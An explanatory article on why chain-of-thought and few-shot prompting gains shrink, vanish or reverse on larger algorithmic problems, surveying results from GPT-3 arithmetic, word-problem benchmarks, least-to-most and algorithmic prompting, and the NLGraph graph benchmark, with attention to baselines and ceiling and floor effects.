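# When chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting stop helping on harder algorithmic problems

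## Prompting methods, algorithmic tasks and how a gain is measured

Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting are ways to raise a language model's accuracy by changing its prompt, without changing the model. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question, while a chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write intermediate steps before it answers. Both methods raised accuracy on many reasoning tests between 2020 and 2022. Researchers who then tried them on algorithmic problems, such as finding routes through a network, planning and long arithmetic, often found that the benefit shrank as the problems got harder, and sometimes that it vanished or reversed. The meaning of that finding depends a good deal on which problems count as harder and which two conditions the researchers compared.

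### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. From the prompt it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one piece, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text until it produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit. The pieces are called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character; OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. If the question is q and the model writes tokens c₁ to c_L, the probability of the whole output is a product:

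P(c₁ … c_L | q) = P(c₁ | q) × P(c₂ | q, c₁) × … × P(c_L | q, c₁ … c_{L−1})

Each token the model generates depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Any intermediate result, right or wrong, therefore becomes input for the next step once the model writes it down.

Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn.

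The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including both the prompt and the output. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first few-shot results in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, while Anthropic's *Context windows* lists models with up to 1 million. GPT-3's small window constrained the early experiments. A sentence describing one link in a network takes roughly a dozen tokens, so four example networks with 40 links each would nearly fill the window before any solutions were added.

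### The prompting methods

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defines the basic terms. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction or question and no examples. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in that paper because that was how many would fit in the prompt. The examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. The paper also calls few-shot prompting in-context learning.

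In those examples, each question came with only its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced few-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which adds a written solution between the question and the answer, so that every example becomes a triple of input, chain of thought and output. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then dropped the examples and added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step." This zero-shot CoT method calls the model twice. The first call produces the reasoning, and the second sends the question and the reasoning back with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that the model gives an answer that a program can extract.

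A small route problem shows the difference. Roads join four towns, A to D, and the task is to find the shortest path from A to D. (Computer scientists call such a map a graph, the towns its nodes and the roads its edges.)

| Method | Text of the prompt | Output the user hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Roads: A–B 2 km, A–C 5, B–C 1, B–D 6, C–D 2. Find the shortest path from A to D. The answer is | A, B, C, D, 5 km. |
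| Few-shot | Roads: P–Q 4 km, P–R 1, R–Q 2. Find the shortest path from P to Q. The answer is P, R, Q, 3 km. Roads: A–B 2 km, A–C 5, B–C 1, B–D 6, C–D 2. Find the shortest path from A to D. The answer is | A, B, C, D, 5 km. |
| Few-shot CoT | Roads: P–Q 4 km, P–R 1, R–Q 2. Find the shortest path from P to Q. Going direct takes 4. Going through R takes 1 + 2 = 3, which is less. The answer is P, R, Q, 3 km. Roads: A–B 2 km, A–C 5, B–C 1, B–D 6, C–D 2. Find the shortest path from A to D. | A, B, D takes 2 + 6 = 8. A, C, D takes 5 + 2 = 7. A, B, C, D takes 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. A, C, B, D takes 5 + 1 + 6 = 12. The answer is A, B, C, D, 5 km. |
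| Zero-shot CoT | Roads: A–B 2 km, A–C 5, B–C 1, B–D 6, C–D 2. Find the shortest path from A to D. Let's think step by step. | Reasoning in the model's own format, then a final answer after the second call. |

The few-shot prompts in the table show a map of three towns and ask about a map of four. Solving test problems larger than the examples requires what researchers call length generalization. A study can therefore change the size of the test problems, the examples, or both.

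Examples also show what an answer should look like. Brown and colleagues remarked that the zero-shot setting is in some cases "unfairly hard", because even a person might not know what format the questioner wants. Some of the improvement from zero-shot to few-shot may come only from seeing the format.

Two further methods build on chains of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, self-consistency, which samples many chains for the same question and takes a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. If five chains for the road problem end in 5, 7, 5, 8 and 5 km, the vote returns 5. The method relies on sound reasoning tending to reach the same answer and mistakes tending to produce different ones. Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is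 easy for distances but more awkward for paths, since two equally short paths would split the correct votes.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) addressed problems harder than the examples in the prompt. Their method has two stages, each with its own few-shot prompt. The model first breaks the problem into a list of easier subproblems. It then solves them in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a list of words. Once the model has found that "think, machine" gives "ke", it needs only the last letter of "learning" to get "keg" for the three-word list. For the road problem, least-to-most prompting could have the model find the distance from A to the nearest town (B, 2 km), then to the next nearest (C, 3 km through B), then to D (5 km through C).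 This is more or less Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard textbook procedure for shortest paths.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), to write long reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In the notation of *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), such a model turns a question q into a chain of thought c and then a response a. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls the tokens of that chain reasoning tokens. They need not appear in the visible reply, so a "direct answer" from such a model may involve hidden reasoning.

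### What makes a task algorithmic

Here, a task is algorithmic if a known step-by-step procedure solves it, a program can check the answer, and the experimenter can set the size of the problem. This includes finding a shortest path, sorting a list, multiplying long numbers and planning how to restack a pile of blocks, but not explaining why a character in a novel lied.

*RLVE* (2025) builds such tasks for training models. Each task has a question template, a program that generates problems, a program that verifies answers, and a whole number d that sets the difficulty. In the sorting task, a larger d means a longer list. For graphs, the usual generator picks a number of nodes n and an edge probability p, then joins each pair of nodes with probability p.

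Generators are useful for studying prompting mostly because they give the researcher control. A researcher can hold the wording constant and raise n from 5 to 10 to 20, whereas with a fixed set of exam questions they have to guess which ones are harder and by how much. New problems are also easy to produce, which reduces the risk that the test questions were in the model's training text. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 such generators, give this as one reason for generating problems rather than collecting them. But even when a particular map is new, the training text almost certainly included Dijkstra's algorithm, and probably many small worked examples of it.

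Many algorithmic problems have several right answers, so *ReSyn* (2026) pairs each question with an automatic verifier instead of a stored answer. Even with automatic checking, two scores can rate the same answer differently. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, introduced NLGraph, a benchmark of eight kinds of graph problem written in English. They scored its shortest-path problems in two ways. Exact match gives credit only for a valid path of the smallest length, while partial credit gives 1/r to the r-th shortest path. On the map above, the answer A, C, D is second best of four, so it earns 0 under exact match and 0.5 under partial credit. A prompting method that moves a model from poor paths to nearly shortest ones would show no gain on exact match.

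### Two meanings of "harder"

One algorithmic problem can be harder than another because it is larger or because it is a different task that needs a different algorithm. A shortest-path problem with 20 towns is harder than one with 5 because the same procedure takes more steps. The Hamilton path problem, which asks for a route that visits every town exactly once, is harder than shortest path because nobody knows a general procedure for it whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of towns.

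Studies often mix the two, so "prompting helps less on harder problems" can mean either. The NLGraph paper, for example, is inconsistent about which tasks are hard. Its introduction counts shortest path among the simple tasks and topological sort among the complex ones. (Topological sort means listing items in an order that respects rules such as "u before v".) Its benchmark section reverses this, placing topological sort among the "intuitively easier tasks" and shortest path among the "algorithmically advanced" ones. By textbook standards both are easy, and if anything topological sort takes less computation.

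Even within a task, an "easy" and a "hard" set may differ in more than size. The graphs in NLGraph's easy shortest-path problems have 5 to 10 nodes, edge probabilities of 0.5 to 0.9, and edge lengths from 1 to 4. Those in the hard problems have 11 to 20 nodes, edge probabilities of 0.2 or 0.25, and edge lengths from 1 to 10. A 10-node graph at probability 0.9 has about 40 edges on average, before any filtering, while an 11-node graph at 0.2 has about 11, so some "hard" problems are much shorter to read than some "easy" ones. A drop in accuracy between the two sets could come from the extra nodes, the sparser links or the bigger numbers to add.

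Comparisons across tasks are even harder to interpret. A yes-or-no question about whether two nodes are connected differs from a Hamilton path problem in answer format, output length, the odds of guessing right and, presumably, how often the training text discussed it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, uses its complexity measure mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle rather than to compare puzzles. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, argue more generally that computational complexity is a poor guide to what is hard for a language model. Sorting takes little computation, but the model has to write out the whole list and can make a mistake on any item.

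### The prompting gain

The prompting gain is the accuracy with a prompting method minus the accuracy with a stated baseline on the same problems, in percentage points. Because the interest here lies in what happens as problems grow, it is best to treat it as a function of problem size n:

G(n) = A_method(n) − A_baseline(n)

If a model solves 35% of 12-town problems when it answers directly and 75% when it writes steps, the gain G(12) is 40 points. A negative gain means the method lowered accuracy.

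The formula requires a specified baseline. Wei and colleagues compared few-shot CoT with few-shot prompting, which isolates the effect of the written steps. Kojima and colleagues compared zero-shot CoT mainly with zero-shot prompting. Comparing few-shot CoT with a zero-shot baseline would measure the combined effect of the steps and the examples. Papers could report all three results as "the gain from chain of thought".

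The gain is also limited because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. It can only be small when the baseline is already near 100% (a ceiling effect) or when both conditions are near 0% (a floor effect). The numbers below are invented.

| Towns | Direct answer | With CoT | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | CoT accuracy ÷ direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99% | 3 | 75% | 1.03 |
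| 8 | 70% | 92% | 22 | 73% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 35% | 75% | 40 | 62% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 10% | 40% | 30 | 33% | 4 |
| 24 | 1% | 8% | 7 | 7% | 8 |
| 32 | 0% | 1% | 1 | 1% | undefined |

The problem sizes tested and the measure used both affect whether chain-of-thought prompting appears to help more or less as problems get harder. With the same model and prompts, a test on maps of 4, 8 and 12 towns would show the gain growing, while a test on maps of 12, 24 and 32 towns would show it shrinking. In percentage points, the gain rises and then falls as the maps get larger. As a share of the baseline's errors, it falls throughout the table, and as a ratio, it rises wherever it can be computed.

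At 4 towns the gain is small because only 4 points were available. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calls this headroom and defines it as 1 minus the baseline accuracy. At 32 towns there is plenty of headroom, but the method gains almost nothing. The method does fail at that size, but because direct answers fail too, the result is little evidence about whether written steps have become less useful than direct answers. Small samples make the comparison even harder. NLGraph's standard set has 200 hard shortest-path problems, so a one-point gain there means only two more correct answers.

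On some tasks, a method that fails can still score well above zero. NLGraph's connectivity questions are true-or-false, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. Two methods that both score near 50% may therefore both have stopped working.

Ceiling and floor effects cannot explain every change in gain. Suppose that, between two problem sizes, accuracy falls from 40% to 35% with direct answers and from 70% to 36% with chain-of-thought. The gain has dropped from 30 points to 1 while the baseline stayed far from both ends of the scale, so something about the written steps must have gone wrong. Ceiling and floor effects cannot explain a clearly negative gain either.

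## 2020 to 2022: first results, with larger gains on harder problems

### GPT-3 on sums of two to five digits

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could add and subtract small numbers without being trained specifically for arithmetic. Brown and colleagues tested it with and without solved examples in the prompt. With the examples, it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the scores for both conditions up to five digits, but gives 80.4% for three-digit addition.

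| Digits (GPT-3, 2020) | Addition, zero-shot | Addition, few-shot | Gain | Subtraction, zero-shot | Subtraction, few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100.0% | 23.1 | 58.0% | 98.9% | 40.9 |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% | 46.2 | 48.3% | 94.2% | 45.9 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 21.5 | 7.5% | 26.8% | 19.3 |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% | 8.7 | 0.8% | 9.9% | 9.1 |

For both operations, the gain rises from two digits to three and then falls. Two-digit addition gained only 23.1 points because that brought it to 100%. A ceiling doesn't explain the fall after three digits, since four-digit addition had room to gain 96 points and gained 21.5. Measured as a ratio, though, the gain keeps growing, from 1.3 times the baseline accuracy at two digits to 14 times at five.

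These scores are long out of date. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many weights as GPT-3, got every simple addition and subtraction right without fine-tuning for arithmetic.

### Written steps on word problems

The first chain-of-thought results seemed to show the opposite, with larger gains on harder problems. Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved word problems by hand, including the reasoning, and put the same eight before every question from four sets of arithmetic word problems. A fifth, multiple-choice set had its own four examples. The baseline was an ordinary few-shot prompt without the reasoning. They ran both prompts on five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, using greedy decoding.

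One of the sets, GSM8K, contains grade-school problems that take several steps. Another, MAWPS, has four parts. Problems in SingleOp, SingleEq and AddSub take only one or two steps, while those in MultiArith take more. Each cell below gives accuracy without written steps, accuracy with them, and the gain.

| Problem set (2022 scores) | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 73.2 → 76.2 (+3.0) | 90.9 → 88.8 (−2.1) | 94.1 → 94.1 (0) |
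| SingleEq | 48.8 → 58.7 (+9.9) | 82.7 → 86.6 (+3.9) | 86.5 → 92.3 (+5.8) |
| AddSub | 43.0 → 51.9 (+8.9) | 83.3 → 81.3 (−2.0) | 93.9 → 91.9 (−2.0) |
| MultiArith | 7.6 → 44.9 (+37.3) | 33.8 → 91.7 (+57.9) | 42.2 → 94.7 (+52.5) |
| GSM8K | 6.5 → 14.3 (+7.8) | 15.6 → 46.9 (+31.3) | 17.9 → 56.9 (+39.0) |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting has "larger performance gains for more-complicated problems", and contrasted GSM8K with SingleOp. Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, as they acknowledged, because PaLM already solved 94.1% of SingleOp without written steps. But LaMDA's results suggest that the ceiling isn't the only cause. LaMDA solved 73.2% of SingleOp without written steps, and adding them gained only 3.0 points, which removed 11% of its errors. On MultiArith, written steps removed 40% of its errors. They presumably help less on SingleOp because its problems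 take only one step.

The same table shows that the gain did not keep growing as problems got harder. GSM8K had the lowest baseline of the five sets, yet all three models gained less on it than on MultiArith. This is weak evidence about problem size, because GSM8K questions differ from MultiArith questions in the number of steps and are also harder to turn into equations. Still, the paper that introduced the method already showed the gain rising and then falling.

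Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself caused the gains. In one test they replaced it with a row of dots, which lets the model generate extra tokens without writing any content, and in another they put it after the answer. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 6.4% with dots and 6.1% with the reasoning last, about the same as the 6.5% baseline and well below the 14.3% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Small models often did worse when they wrote out steps. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fell from 8.8% to 3.5% across MAWPS, and Wei and colleagues described the chains from small models as fluent but illogical.

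Kojima and colleagues found a similar pattern without using any examples. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, their "Let's think step by step" prompt raised accuracy by 61 points on MultiArith, to 78.7%, and by about 30 points on GSM8K, to 40.7%. Accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 78.0% on SingleEq and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, although both had room to improve by more than 25 points.

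In the coin-flip test by Kojima and colleagues, the gain depended heavily on a detail of the baseline. The task was to determine whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each flipped it or left it alone. Zero-shot accuracy was 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many answers were in the wrong format. Zero-shot CoT scored 91.4%, an apparent gain of 78.6 points. When they ended both prompts with "The answer is", the scores were 53.8% and 87.8%, and the gain shrank to 34 points.

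### Inputs longer than the examples

Wei and colleagues couldn't control the length of existing word problems, so they added two artificial tasks whose length they could set, last-letter concatenation and the coin flip. The examples in the last-letter prompt used two-word names, and the test names had two, three or four words. With written steps, PaLM 540B solved nearly all the two-word names, 94.8% of the three-word names and 63.0% of the four-word names. LaMDA 137B dropped from 77.5% at two words to 13.5% at four. Without written steps, both models failed on the longer names.

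The coin-flip examples involved two people, and their reasoning counted the flips and then checked whether the count was odd. On two-person problems, written steps raised LaMDA 137B's accuracy from 49.0%, no better than guessing, to 99.6%. PaLM 540B solved them even without written steps. With three or four people, direct answers failed but written steps still helped the larger models, although accuracy was lower than with two. LaMDA's two-person score also depended on the wording of the examples, and was only 71.4% when a different co-author wrote the reasoning.

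Wei and colleagues took these results to mean that chain-of-thought prompting helps with length generalization. It did help compared with direct answers, but PaLM still lost more than a third of its accuracy on the last-letter task when the names grew by only two words. Other researchers later re-tested both tasks on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting to fix this weakness. They tested it on lists of 4 to 12 words, with 500 lists at each length, using code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The prompt contained two examples, one with two words and one with three.

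| Words in list (2022 scores) | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Few-shot prompting scored zero at every length, so the gain from chain of thought equals its accuracy, and it shrinks from 84.2 points to 31.8 as length increases. The gain from least-to-most prompting over chain of thought grows from 9.8 points to 42.2. Whether the experiment shows a shrinking or a growing gain therefore depends on the baseline. Errors that build up over many steps could produce both trends.

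In one 12-word problem, the model named all twelve last letters correctly in its chain of thought and then dropped an "e" when it joined them. Least-to-most prompting avoids that long join by adding one letter at a time. Even so, 19 of the 20 least-to-most failures that Zhou and colleagues examined at 12 words involved a mistake in joining. Using eight examples instead of two helped chain-of-thought prompting only a little, raising its accuracy to 38.4% at 12 words.

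The contrast was sharper on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In a May 2022 paper, code-davinci-002 scored 16.7% with few-shot prompting, 16.2% with chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most on the part of the test with the longest action sequences. Written steps alone did not improve accuracy, and the model needed a demonstration of how to break a long command into short ones.

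On GSM8K, where each problem breaks down differently, least-to-most prompting had a much smaller advantage. With one two-step problem as the example, it scored 45.2% on problems of five or more steps, against 39.1% for chain of thought, but on two-step problems it scored 74.5% against 76.7%. Zhou and colleagues reported that the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems once a person supplied the right breakdown. They also cautioned that a prompt that teaches the breakdown for one kind of problem usually doesn't work for another.

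### Prompting compared with training

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared prompting with fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on one task and so changes its weights. One task was parity, in which the model must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. (The coin flip is the same problem in words.) They fine-tuned LaMDA models of 244 million to 64 billion weights on strings of 10 to 21 digits. The models did very well at those lengths but much worse on longer strings, and making the model larger hardly helped.

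Fine-tuning the models to write out their steps did not solve the problem either. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in early steps that they had done correctly on shorter ones. Anil and colleagues traced these mistakes to distraction by digits that the current step did not need. When they hid all of those digits, the models generalized perfectly to longer strings.

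A prompt with a few short coin-flip examples worked better. Without fine-tuning, a LaMDA model with 128 billion weights could follow the pattern for up to 20 flips with an accuracy that Anil and colleagues called "highly nontrivial". Wei and colleagues' examples counted flips, whereas these stated which side was up after every person's turn, so a longer problem needed more repetitions of the same small step without any step getting harder. Anil and colleagues called the model's ability to follow this pattern "variable length template matching".

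They concluded that models can pick up patterns from a prompt that "extrapolate to arbitrary lengths", and that some skills are easier to learn from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even with unlimited training data. Their evidence was more limited, since the coin-flip test stopped at 20. Their other task was to track true-or-false values through a short computer program, and there the prompted model did not extend to longer programs nearly as well.

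### Writing the whole algorithm into the prompt

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) wrote the most detailed prompts of the period for *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*. They argued that ordinary worked examples leave the rules too ambiguous. For instance, an example that adds 182 and 376 might record a carry of 0 from the ones column (2 + 6) and a carry of 1 from the tens column (8 + 7). This fits both the correct rule, that a column carries when its sum is above 9, and the incorrect rule that the tens column always carries.

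Their algorithmic prompt removes the ambiguity by writing out the rule each time. If a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry into it, the prompt computes:

s = a + b + c

digit to write = s mod 10 (the remainder after dividing s by 10)

carry to the next column = (s − digit) / 10

The first example in the prompt is 128 + 367:

| Column | Digits not yet processed | Sum | Digit written | Carry out | Answer so far |
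|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1, 2, 8 and 3, 6, 7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | (15 − 5) / 10 = 1 | 5 |
| Tens | 1, 2 and 3, 6 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 | (9 − 9) / 10 = 0 | 9, 5 |
| Hundreds | 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 4 | (4 − 4) / 10 = 0 | 4, 9, 5 |

The prompt copies out the unprocessed digits at every step, so the model takes the last digit of each list instead of having to find, say, the seventh digit of a long number. The chain-of-thought prompt for the same sum is much less detailed: 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495.

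Zhou, Nova and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 three such examples, with answers of up to five digits, and tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits. Beyond that length, the model began to run out of space in its context window. At 19 digits, the algorithmic prompt scored 90.5% and few-shot prompting scored 9.5%. The gain grew with the length of the sums, because few-shot accuracy fell while the algorithmic prompt stayed close to 100% for most of the range. On multiplication with seven-digit answers, the algorithmic prompt scored 79.7%, against 5.5% for chain of thought. On parity with 20 digits, it scored 95.0%, while the best baseline scored 50%, as expected from guessing.

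Most of the remaining mistakes were copying errors. In the error analysis, the model always added two digits correctly, but it miscopied the second number's remaining digits in about 2% of the problems. Errors tended to start early in a solution, when the lists were longest.

To test whether the model was following the prompt, the researchers put mistakes into the examples. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained a wrong digit, as in "8 + 6 + 0 = 15" for a column with 8 and 7, and dropped to nearly 0% when every step contained one. They took this as confirmation that the model was learning the algorithm from the prompt.

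The test shows that the model relied on the written steps, but the three examples alone did not teach it addition. The model could already add single digits, and it used what it knew about the words in the prompt. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers replaced the labels "Len" and "Max" (for length and maximum) with the misleading "Str" and "Min", though the calculations stayed the same. The prompt seems to have organized skills the model already had into a reliable order.

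Zhou, Nova and colleagues also found that putting the addition procedure inside the solutions to word problems made the model worse at working out what to add. They partly fixed this by passing each sum to a second copy of the model with its own addition prompt, which raised accuracy on 50 word problems with large numbers from 27.4% to 55.8%.

### The belief that examples can teach an algorithm

By the end of 2022, several published results seemed to show that a few examples could teach a model an algorithm. Zhou and colleagues said so directly in their paper on algorithmic prompts, and noted that this would matter because a correctly executed algorithm works on inputs of any size. On this view, models failed on longer problems largely because prompts were unclear and context windows were short, and researchers could expect to fix both.

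However, these successes covered a narrow range of tasks. In each case, a person who already knew the procedure wrote it out in a format that suited one task. The procedures for last letters, coin flips and addition are also simple loops that repeat one small step for each word, flip or digit, and the next step is always clear. But when finding a route through a network or making a plan, the model may have several possible next steps and has to compare them or go back when one fails.

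## 2023: graph problems on which prompting gains shrank

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published NLGraph, a set of graph problems written in English. They concluded that the benefit of elaborate prompting "diminishes with complex problems" and that solved examples sometimes made the model perform worse. Part of their evidence compares different tasks, and part compares small and large graphs on the same task, which is easier to interpret.

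### The eight tasks

| Task | What the model has to find | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Whether any route joins two given nodes | 4 |
| Cycle | Whether the graph contains a loop | 4 |
| Topological sort | An order of the nodes that respects rules such as "u before v" | 5 |
| Shortest path | The route with the smallest total length | 5 |
| Maximum flow | The most that can pass between two nodes through links of limited capacity | 5 |
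| Bipartite matching | An assignment that gives as many applicants as possible a job they want | 5 |
| Hamilton path | A route that visits every node exactly once | 5 |
| Graph neural network | The numbers at each node after one round of adding up its neighbors' numbers | 1 |

The standard set has 5,902 problems. Connectivity, cycle and topological sort have easy (5 to 10 nodes), medium (11 to 25) and hard (26 to 35) levels. The other tasks have only easy and hard levels, mostly with 5 to 10 and 11 to 20 nodes. Connectivity and cycle are yes-or-no questions. The rest require the model to produce a correct solution, and three of them (shortest path, maximum flow and the graph neural network task) also have partial-credit scores.

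Wang and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, with zero-shot, few-shot, zero-shot CoT and few-shot CoT prompts. On some tasks they also used least-to-most prompting or self-consistency. Their abstract also mentions GPT-4, but they tried it on only 19 problems, comparing its answers with GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-4 was clearly better on some of them, giving a valid order for all three topological sort problems while GPT-3.5-turbo gave none. Nineteen problems across eight tasks are far too few to measure how a prompting gain changes with size.

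### Shortest path

| Task and level (text-davinci-003) | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT | Gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, easy | 31.1% | 63.9% | 32.8 |
| Shortest path, hard | 26.0% | 29.5% | 3.5 |
| Cycle, easy | 80.0% | 84.7% | 4.7 |
| Cycle, medium | 70.0% | 63.3% | −6.7 |
| Cycle, hard | 61.0% | 53.3% | −7.7 |
| Connectivity, easy | 93.8% | 94.3% | 0.5 |
| Connectivity, medium | 83.8% | 82.2% | −1.6 |
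| Connectivity, hard | 76.6% | 77.2% | 0.6 |

Shortest path is the best evidence in NLGraph for a shrinking gain. Few-shot accuracy was nearly the same on easy and hard graphs and far from both 0% and 100%, so a floor or ceiling effect can't explain the drop. The gain shrank whichever way it is measured. Chain-of-thought removed 48% of the errors on easy graphs and 5% on hard ones, the ratio of its accuracy to few-shot accuracy fell from 2.1 to 1.1, and its gain under partial credit fell from about 28 points to almost nothing. With 180 easy and 200 hard problems, the 3.5-point gain on hard graphs could be chance, but the 29-point fall in the gain almost certainly isn't.

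What the written steps contained probably matters a lot. The solved examples list "all the paths" from start to finish, add up the length of each and pick the smallest. This works on a small graph, but the number of paths can explode as the graph grows. In a random graph with n nodes and edge probability p, the expected number of paths between two given nodes is

E = Σ (n−2)! / (n−2−k)! × p^(k+1), summed over k from 0 to n−2

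where k is the number of nodes in between. For 20 nodes at probability 0.2, one of the "hard" settings, that comes to about 50,000 paths. Dijkstra's algorithm would handle the same graph in at most 20 rounds. So the experiment tested written steps that followed a poor procedure, and a prompt that demonstrated a better one might have kept more of its gain.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some easy graphs have far more paths than some hard ones. With 10 nodes at probability 0.5, an easy graph has about 580 expected paths, while a hard one with 11 nodes at 0.2 has about 5. The model must often have found the right answer on easy graphs from an incomplete list. But an incomplete list can leave out the shortest path. On a graph with seven nodes, GPT-4 listed 18 paths from node 2 to node 3 and reported a shortest length of 5, but it missed the path 2, 0, 5, 3, which has length 4.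 Wang and colleagues also found that text-davinci-003's accuracy with written steps fell steadily as the number of nodes on the shortest path increased.

When the problems described nodes as cities and edges as roads, chain-of-thought prompting still helped less on harder graphs, beating few-shot prompting by 32.2 points on easy graphs and 7.5 on hard ones. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) tested the same kinds of prompt on basic graph tasks and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt described the graph.

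In the city version, zero-shot CoT scored 6.7% on easy graphs under exact match but 65.4% under partial credit. A path that isn't the shortest gets at most half a point, so if exact match had accepted every shortest path, the partial-credit score could have been at most about 53%. Exact match must have rejected some correct paths, perhaps because of their format or a wrong total, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning was bad.

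### Cycles and connectivity

On cycle detection, text-davinci-003 scored 50% without examples on easy, medium and hard graphs, the same as guessing. Examples with only answers raised accuracy to 80% on easy graphs, 70% on medium and 61% on hard, so the gain over zero-shot prompting shrank from 30 points to 11. Adding written steps to the examples lowered accuracy on medium and hard graphs.

A possible reason is that a model can answer without tracing a loop. *GraphDC* (Li and Cui, 2026) reports that NLGraph's cycle graphs have on average 20.87 nodes and 20.86 edges, and any graph with at least as many edges as nodes must contain a cycle. A model that roughly judges the length of the edge list could therefore do better than one that traces the graph carefully but makes a mistake halfway. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues tested for shortcuts only on connectivity.

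The negative gain also did not appear with code-davinci-002, the only other model they tested to any real extent. On the three levels of the cycle task, this model scored 58.0%, 50.0% and 49.8% with few-shot prompting and 60.7%, 66.8% and 69.0% with CoT, so the gain grew from 2.7 points to 19.3. Wang and colleagues describe its results as mostly similar to the main ones, but on cycle detection the trend is the opposite. The 69.0% is somewhat suspect, because it fell to 53.8% with self-consistency, and a majority vote would normally help a model that is right that often. On easy shortest-path problems, the model gained only 1.7 points from CoT, and its solutions to the hard ones were so long that the paper gives no CoT score for them.

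On connectivity, the gain from examples over zero-shot prompting rose slightly with difficulty, from 10 points on easy graphs to about 13 on hard ones. Written steps made almost no difference at any graph size.

The hard connectivity graphs are also easier than their size suggests. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, pointed out that they are so densely linked that most routes are very short. For a random graph with N nodes, the average distance between two nodes is approximately

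(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 1/2

The formula gives 1.8 links for 26 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, the sparsest hard setting. For 10 nodes at 0.3, which NLGraph classes as easy, it gives 2.1, though it is rough for such a small graph. The hard problems have much longer lists of edges than the easy ones, but not longer routes. Rameshkumar and colleagues reran the hard problems and required a full path instead of a yes or no. GPT-4o got 75% right, about the same as text-davinci-003 got with examples on the yes-or-no question, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini got 96% and 99%.

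### Tasks on which prompting did not help

On topological sort and maximum flow, chain-of-thought prompting generally did worse than few-shot prompting, with or without self-consistency. Least-to-most prompting didn't help on topological sort either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model failed to learn to write correct intermediate steps for these tasks.

The partial-credit scores for maximum flow complicate this. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score from 24.8% to 17.0% on easy graphs but raised it from 12.4% to 22.1% on hard ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score on hard graphs to guessing, because self-consistency lowered it to 8.6%. They may be right, but if we take the score at face value, the gain on maximum flow grew with graph size.

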